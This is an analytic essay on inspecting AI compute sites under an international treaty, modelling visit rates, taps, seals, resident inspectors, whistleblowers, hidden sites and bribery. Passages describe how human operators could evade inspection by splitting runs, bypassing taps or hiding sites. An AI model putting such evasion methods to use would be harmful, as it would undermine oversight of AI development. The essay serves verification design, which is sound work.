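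An AI inspectorate might struggle to hire inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Even at $500,000 each, 345 inspectors would cost about $170 million a year, while the 10 million chips they monitored would be worth over $300 billion at the 2025 price of an H100. Money is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle to inspections, at least for catching violations that last several months.

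At New START's rate of 18 inspections a year, inspectors would visit each of 500 sites about once every 28 years. They would have less than a 1% chance of catching a three-month violation at a given site. That rate is a poor guide for data centres because the treaty's inspectors checked far fewer bases.

An inspector can save visits by setting different detection targets for different sites, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest. Suppose the inspector wants a 90% chance of detecting a three-month violation at the 100 largest sites and a 50% chance at the other 400. This would take about 2,540 visits a year, or 15,200 inspector-days, almost exactly the IAEA's workload in 2021.

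If visits were random, some sites would go long periods without one. At 3.5 visits a year, one site in 32 gets no visit in a given year, which is 12 or 13 of the 400 smaller sites. The inspector would have to resist pressure to visit these sites on a fixed date instead, because a visit the operator can predict deters less.

### Splitting a run among sites

An operator could split a forbidden run among several sites, each too small to attract much attention. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that sites with around 5,000 chips could carry out a large run together, so inspectors may have to monitor relatively small sites too.

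But dividing the run also gives inspectors more places to find it. If k sites take part and inspectors visit each one independently λ times a year, the chance of catching the run is

1 − exp(−kλ(1 − β)T)

where T is its length in years. At 3.5 visits a year, a three-month run at one site has a 50% chance of detection. If the operator spreads the run over four sites that get the same number of visits, its chance of detection is 94%.

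The visit rate at small sites can therefore be lower. Suppose a forbidden run needs 10,000 chips for three months. If all 20.2 million chips were in sites of 10,000, the inspector would need to make about 7,000 visits a year to meet the 50% threshold. If they were in sites of 1,000, a run would have to use ten sites, so each site would need a tenth as many visits and the total would still be about 7,000.

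The total stays the same only if a visit to any one of the sites can expose the run, which is doubtful. A site that contributes a tenth of the chips may look less suspicious, and an operator could hide its share of the run among permitted work. If this raises β from 0.2 to 0.6, the total doubles to 14,000 visits.

### When monitors watch between visits

Inspectors could leave cameras and seals at a site to show whether anyone had moved chips between visits. Avellar and Grunewald also describe a way to check a chip's location remotely, by measuring how long the chip takes to answer signals from trusted servers. They suggest using this check first and sending inspectors when something looks wrong.

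Network monitors, or taps, copy the data passing through a cable. nacicankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* explains that a tap would record the time and a digital fingerprint of each message, while the operator kept the contents. The inspector could later check whether the recorded traffic was consistent with the operator's declared work. For a $1 billion data centre, taps on its links to the outside world would cost less than $100,000. Taps on the links between its chips would cost roughly $2 million to $15 million, because those links carry far more data.

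*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) also proposes recording the traffic between a data centre and the outside world. It does not address undeclared computing, so inspectors would still have to visit to confirm that the building contained no chips outside the monitored network.

Let m be the chance that the monitors raise an alarm during a violation. The violation escapes only if the monitors and the visits both miss it. If they fail independently, the condition for deterrence is

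(1 − m) × exp(−λ(1 − β)T) ≤ 1 − t

where t is the deterrence threshold. The next table gives the visits needed per site per year at a threshold of 90%, with β = 0.2. The values of m are assumptions.

| Chance that monitors raise an alarm (m) | Two-week violation | Three-month violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.8 | 11.5 |
| 50% | 52.3 | 8 |
| 80% | 22.5 | 3.5 |
| 90% | 0 | 0 |

The last row is misleading, because monitors keep working only if someone protects them. An operator planning a forbidden run would first look for a way around the tap. If nobody visited, m could fall from 90% to zero without the inspector knowing.

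Inspectors would therefore spend visits checking the equipment instead of searching for the violation. They would read the seals, trace the cables and confirm that each device was the one they had installed. Ansari argues that the equipment does not have to be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence, as it does with IAEA seals.

That evidence can last much longer than the violation. Suppose an operator breaks a seal, bypasses the tap for a two-week run, and then restores everything except the seal. At 3.5 visits a year, again with β = 0.2, inspectors have a 10% chance of catching the run in progress. Their chance of finding the broken seal is 50% within three months and 94% within a year.

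If inspectors discover a forbidden training run only after it ends, the operator already has the model. Late discovery deters violations only if a penalty can still outweigh the model's value to the operator. To stop the run, inspectors would need seals or cameras that report tampering at once.

Checking a few dozen monitors should also take less time than sampling servers. If each visit takes two inspectors one day (an assumption), visiting 500 sites 3.5 times a year each would take about 3,500 inspector-days. That is enough to reach the 90% threshold for three-month violations if the monitors have an 80% chance of raising an alarm. Reaching the same threshold without monitors would take 34,500 inspector-days.

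False alarms could use up much of this saving. If the monitors at each site raised one false alarm a month and every alarm required a visit, the inspector would make 6,000 extra visits a year, more than three times the routine number. One false alarm per site per year would add only 500. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring mistakes other work for AI training, so it is unclear which figure is closer to the truth.

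A simpler protection limits what the chips can do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests connecting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group but very slow links to the rest of the site. The chips could still run existing text models, but they could not efficiently train a large new one together. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. An operator would need time to rewire thousands of chips before starting a forbidden run.

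### When inspectors should stay

For very short violations, stationing inspectors at the site takes fewer inspector-days than sending them on random visits. Scher and colleagues point out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. Two residents at a compute site, each working an assumed 220 days a year, would use 440 inspector-days. That equals about 73 visits of six inspector-days each, slightly fewer than the 75 needed for two-week violations at the 90% threshold.

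Resident inspectors at 500 sites would use 220,000 inspector-days a year, about 15 times the IAEA's total. Some arms control agreements have used more people per site. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount that 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left. Thirty inspectors at each of 500 compute sites would total 15,000, so permanent teams of that size make sense only for a handful of the largest sites.

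Resident inspectors who work only in the daytime would also need monitors for nights and weekends, because a 28-hour run could otherwise fit between Friday evening and Monday morning.

### Shorter and cheaper training runs

Visit rates would have to rise as training became more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. If a dangerous model takes three months to train at a site today, a model of the same capability would take one month there in a year and ten days in two years.

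| Years from now | Length of the run | Visits per year, 50% threshold, β = 0.2 | Inspector-days, 500 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 months | 3.5 | 10,400 |
| 1 | 1 month | 10.4 | 31,200 |
| 2 | 10 days | 31 | 93,600 |

The operator could instead keep the run at three months and use a third as many chips. The visit rate per site would then stay the same, but inspectors would have to cover sites a third as large. If every chip belonged to a site just big enough for such a run, the number of sites would triple, and so would the total number of visits.

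Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. A similar advance would raise the required visit rate for a three-month violation from 3.5 to 25 a year, possibly before the inspector knew about the advance.

The draft treaty would slow this trend by banning much of the research behind it. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body could also lower the computing limits immediately, for an initial 30 days. An inspectorate would need similar freedom to raise its visit rates, since a fixed annual number of visits, like New START's, could be far too low within a year.

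## Where the models fail for states and AI developers

The visit rates for AI compute sites assume that the inspector knows how much the inspectee would gain from a violation, and that the inspectee is a single actor who weighs that gain against the risk of being caught. They also assume that violations happen where inspectors can look, that any discovery comes early enough to matter, and that visits don't harm compliant sites. Governments and AI developers both fit these assumptions badly, though they don't always depart from the same ones.

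### Unknown gains and losses

In their 2010 study, Avenhaus and Krieger could work out when inspectors should visit a nuclear plant but not how often, because practitioners had not estimated what a state would gain and lose by cheating. Ten years later, they still wrote in their book that such estimates would be very rough or impossible in many applications.

For an AI developer, an inspector's guess could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. A company in a race may believe that the first firm to train a much more capable model will take most of the market. If visits come at random moments and a violation lasts T years, the number of visits needed per year is

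λ = ln(1 + g/b)/[(1 − β)T]

The table applies this to a three-month violation, with visits that miss one violation in five.

| Penalty, relative to the gain the inspector assumes | Visits per year if the guess is right | Visits per year if the gain is ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| 99 times | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 9 times | 0.5 | 3.7 |
| 4 times | 1.1 | 6.3 |
| equal | 3.5 | 12 |
| one-ninth | 11.5 | 22.6 |

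The logarithm reduces the effect of the error when the penalty is light. But if the inspector has assumed that the penalty equals the gain, correcting this mistake at 500 sites would raise the workload from 10,400 to about 36,000 inspector-days a year. If the inspector kept to 3.5 visits per site, the developer's expected gain from cheating would be 4.5 times the penalty.

Governments' gains are even harder to estimate. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause during which a leading country and a follower both stop improving their most advanced AI. The example assumes that strategic control is worth four times as much as everything else a country gets from surviving, and Gan says no evidence guides either value. With these values, both countries are willing to pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating for 18.9 months. If the leader expected 55% of the control in an open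 race instead of 50%, the follower would gain less from the pause, and the period would shrink to 10.8 months.

Avenhaus and Krieger respond by falling back on the detection-time models, which need only technical inputs, and call this a second-best approach. But someone has to decide how short the detection time should be, and that decision depends on the unknown payoffs. Suppose a violation earns a steady amount each month and the penalty cancels out five months of gains. Three visits a year at random moments are then enough to deter it. If the monthly gains are ten times larger, the same penalty cancels out only half a month of gains, and the inspector needs 30 visits a year.

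For a single state, choosing a detection probability amounts to choosing a ratio of penalty to gain. Avenhaus and Krieger point out that this fails when states have different incentives, because one probability can't be right for all of them. They report that IAEA administrators tried to use one anyway, and that the statistician Carl Bennett said the administrators wanted "a technical solution of a political problem".

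### Divided states and companies

Avenhaus and Krieger assume that an operator who cheats at all will plan the violation as well as possible. This is a cautious assumption for estimating detection, since a careless violator is easier to catch, but it can lead to overestimating deterrence. Someone who ignores the penalty, or won't face it, may violate at visit rates that would deter a rational state.

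In a company, a research manager might win a promotion with a forbidden training run while the shareholders pay the fine. If the penalty weighs only a tenth as much on the person who decides, the required visits are the same as if the gain were ten times larger. The last column of the table therefore applies here too, unless managers face penalties of their own.

Divisions within a state can also help the inspector. Coe and Vaynman (2019) recount in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that Iraq kept most of its biological weapons programme secret for years after the Gulf War, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family dispute. In the 1980s, the Soviet military resisted foreign inspections, but the political leaders decided that it was mainly hiding waste and incompetence, and overruled it. A New Books Network summary of Vaynman's 2026 book, *Enemies in Agreement*, says that changes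 of leadership and social unrest can make arms control possible. They could presumably also change what a state wants after it has signed an agreement.

Reports from insiders could replace many visits. Suppose 50 people know about a forbidden three-month run, and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in time. The chance of at least one report is then 39%. If the penalty equals the gain, the inspector needs about one visit a year instead of 3.5. But Baker and colleagues warn that whistleblower programmes depend on the number and loyalty of accomplices. If the operator picks people who are ten times less likely to talk, the chance of a report falls to 5%, and the inspector needs 3.2 visits a year.

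A government can pick such people more easily than a company can. A developer's employee can report to a government that can protect them, but an employee of a secret state project would have to inform on their own government, perhaps to a foreign inspector, and might face prison for it.

### Violations at hidden sites

Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden data centres as a separate task from checking declared ones, but success at one affects the value of the other. *Inspection Games with Local and Global Allocation Bounds* (Deutsch, Golany and colleagues, 2013) models an inspector who can spend only a limited effort at each site. If the inspectee would still benefit from violating at some site under the maximum effort there, it violates, however large the inspector's total budget. It chooses the site where it still gains the most. A hidden site is the extreme case, because inspectors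 can't visit it.

In the earlier example, a state had three declared sites where a violation was worth 60, 30 and 10, and it would lose 90 if caught. Inspectors could deter violations at all three with 13.5 visits a year. Now suppose the state could also build a hidden site where a violation is worth 30, and foreign intelligence has a one in twelve chance of finding it. Cheating there is worth 20 on average. Six visits a year, divided between the two most valuable declared sites, are enough to reduce the expected gain at every declared site to 20 or less. The other 7.5 visits add no deterrence unless intelligence improves, because the state can cheat at the hidden site instead. The full programme deters violations at every site only if the chance of finding the hidden one reaches 25%.

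Deutsch and colleagues also found that a larger inspection budget can leave the inspector worse off. If the inspectee violates only at the most tempting site, the inspector can make all its visits there. A few more visits may reduce the expected gain from violating there until a second site is equally tempting. The inspectee then splits its violations between the two sites, but nearly all the visits still go to the first, so the inspector catches fewer violations.

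Avenhaus and Krieger suggest that β can represent the chance that all safeguards measures together miss a violation, not just the chance that a check of the seals misses it. This would let an inspector include intelligence and satellite images without changing the formulas. However, an inspector can calculate β for a sample of seals but can only guess it for a search for secret buildings.

Displacement is mainly a problem with states. A government can use its own security services and electricity companies to hide a site. A developer would have to hide one from a government with police powers, unless that government was helping the developer or deliberately ignoring the site.

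### Violations that can't be undone

If inspectors find stolen plutonium, they can put it back under seal, but a finished AI model is a set of files that the developer can copy to another country before anyone imposes a penalty. Confiscating the chips would then prevent only the next violation.

Suppose a model is worth 100 to a developer and the penalty for a forbidden run is 60, whether inspectors discover it in progress or afterwards. If they discover it in progress, the developer also loses the model. If inspectors could never discover a run after it ended, they would need a 62.5% chance of catching it in progress to deter it. If they were certain to discover it afterwards, a developer that finished the run would still come out 40 ahead, so inspectors would need a 40% chance of catching it in progress. For a three-month run, certain discovery afterwards reduces the required visits from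 4.9 to 2.6 a year, but it can't replace them.

Deterrence is also a less adequate goal when a violation can't be reversed. In Gan's example, a country that secretly resumes development gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if the other side finds out in time. Deterrence therefore requires a 0.7/2.2, or 32%, chance of detection in time. Monitoring at that level deters a government that calculates as the model assumes, but a government that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time. Cutting its chance of success to 10% would take six times as much monitoring. At the start of the pause, the most monitoring the two countries would agree to pay for leaves a 51% chance of success.

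Deutsch and colleagues cite a model by Haphuriwat and colleagues that reaches a similar conclusion. Partial inspection can deter violations in theory, but the inspector will probably have to inspect everything unless retaliation would be very damaging to the violator.

The modellers can answer with critical-time games, which count a late discovery as a failure. An inspector can calculate a visit rate from the critical time and the risk governments will tolerate, without knowing the gain from a violation or the penalty for it. If governments accept a 10% chance that a three-month training run finishes undetected, the inspector needs 11.5 visits a year. Governments still have to agree on the acceptable risk, and one that expects catastrophe from a forbidden model will want a much lower figure than one that fears only losing its lead.

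A developer that finishes a forbidden model is still subject to courts, which can order it to delete the files, though they may not find every copy. A state, however, might use its new model to resist the penalty, for example by improving its cyberattacks. The violation would then reduce b as well as securing g.

### Visits that expose secrets

Inspectors also learn things that have nothing to do with compliance. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is the main reason arms control is so rare. Monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement. If deterring cheating requires more openness than that limit allows, no agreement is possible.

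In their model, if openness were harmless, the two sides could always reach an agreement, however strong the temptation to cheat, because they could keep opening up until they were sure to notice a violation.

In a simplified version, suppose an agreement is worth 10 a year to a state and each visit exposes secrets worth 2. The state will accept at most five visits a year. If the penalty for a three-month violation equals the gain, deterring it takes 3.5 visits a year, which the state would accept. If the penalty is only a ninth of the gain, deterrence takes 11.5 visits, which is more than the state would accept.

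A compliant state can look guilty, as Iraq did. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections, especially of Saddam's palaces and the office responsible for his safety. American officials concluded that he was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that he feared the inspectors would help the United States overthrow him, and report that the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. An automatic penalty for refusing access could therefore punish a compliant government.

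Negotiators can sometimes design agreements that avoid the problem. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it couldn't accept such inspections itself. A later American proposal gave inspectors access to a single missile factory, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships without inspections, because spies could easily see a battleship under construction.

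Satellites can see a large data centre, but not what its chips are computing. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examined how technologies with both civilian and military uses affect arms control. Building on that work, *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) explains that inspectors need more access when the two uses are hard to tell apart, and learn more secrets when the technology is closely integrated with other activities. Both problems apply to AI, and the paper argues that a general agreement to control it is unlikely to succeed. However, it argues that controls on developing superintelligence could work even if the balance between openness and security is less than ideal.

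According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), inspectors who count chips to certify a data centre's computing power might also learn what security systems protect it. A developer's main danger is that a competitor gets its trade secrets. Its government can order it to accept that risk or compensate it, but nobody can order a government to accept a military risk.

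Baker and colleagues propose ways to check models, data and code without showing them to the inspector. These methods could reduce how much each visit reveals, but many of the technologies are unbuilt or untested.

### Inspectors with interests of their own

In the models, the inspector reports whatever it finds, but a real inspector might be bribed. In the standard example, where the gain is 10 and the penalty is 90, a violator would pay up to 100 for the inspector's silence, since that is the difference between getting away with the violation and being caught. Heavier penalties make visits more effective in theory, but they also increase the bribe a violator would be willing to pay. The bribe needn't be cash, since someone inspecting an AI company might hope for a much better-paid job there.

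If one inspector in four would suppress a finding, the detection probability falls from 80% to 60%, and the required visit probability rises from 12.5% to 16.7%. Sending two inspectors with no ties to each other, either of whom can report a violation, lowers the required visit probability to 13.3%.

Bribery is less of a danger when rival states inspect each other, as they do in 95% of the bilateral cases in the arms control data that Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied. But a rival has reasons to spy or to exaggerate what it finds. A neutral organisation could in principle report only whether a state was complying, which would also keep the state's secrets from being exposed. But Coe and Vaynman point out that states may doubt its impartiality, or fear that an adversary will infiltrate it, as the CIA did in Iraq. States may also distrust the equipment. *In Which Areas of Technical AI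 Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* warns that a state that helps develop verification technology could build in a back door and use it to fake compliance.

### Repeated dealings and changing technology

Most of the games end when the inspector catches a violation or the year runs out, but real agreements continue. Continuing should usually help deter violations, because a violator also loses the future benefits of the agreement, which adds to b. Gan expects repeated renewal to make cooperation easier for this reason but does not solve that version of the game.

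The benefit shrinks if both sides expect the agreement to collapse, and in Gan's model the agreement does eventually collapse. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats later can advance faster. At the start, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the leader. After a year it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, although neither country's AI has improved. A ten-month deadline for inspectors to find a violation would be short enough at first but too long a year later. The amount of monitoring required rises until it costs more than the pause is worth to the countries.

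The 18.9-month figure is only illustrative. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the period to at least 31.8 months, while doubling it makes cooperation impossible from the start. The period is also shorter between more equal rivals. A follower six months behind the leader, but with as much computing power, would catch up in 4.4 months.

Inspection rules for AI would become outdated for both states and developers. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the inspection procedures of the Chemical Weapons Convention have stayed largely the same since 1997, while AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. An inspector of AI sites would need to revise its methods as well as the number of visits. Gan suggests a detection deadline that becomes stricter over time, or an earlier end to the pause. Each revision gives the parties another chance to disagree, and a party that expects to gain from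 the old rules has a reason to delay it.

### What the models can still be used for

Some results hold even when the payoffs are unknown. In the formula for λ, the ratio of gain to penalty appears only in the logarithm, so the trade-off between more visits and more thorough ones is the same whatever a violation is worth. An inspector can therefore compare schedules, equipment, and sites where a violation is equally tempting, even if it has little idea how many visits are enough.

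It can also turn the calculation round and ask how large a temptation a given schedule could resist. For a three-month violation and visits that miss one in five, the answers are:

| Visits per year | Largest gain the visits deter |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 times the penalty |
| 4 | 1.2 times the penalty |
| 12 | 10 times the penalty |
| 24 | 121 times the penalty |

Negotiators may find it easier to say whether a rival's gain could exceed ten times the penalty than to estimate the gain. But the last row requires a 99% chance of catching the violation. If one violation in ten happens where inspectors never look, no number of visits will deter a violation whose gain is more than nine times the penalty.
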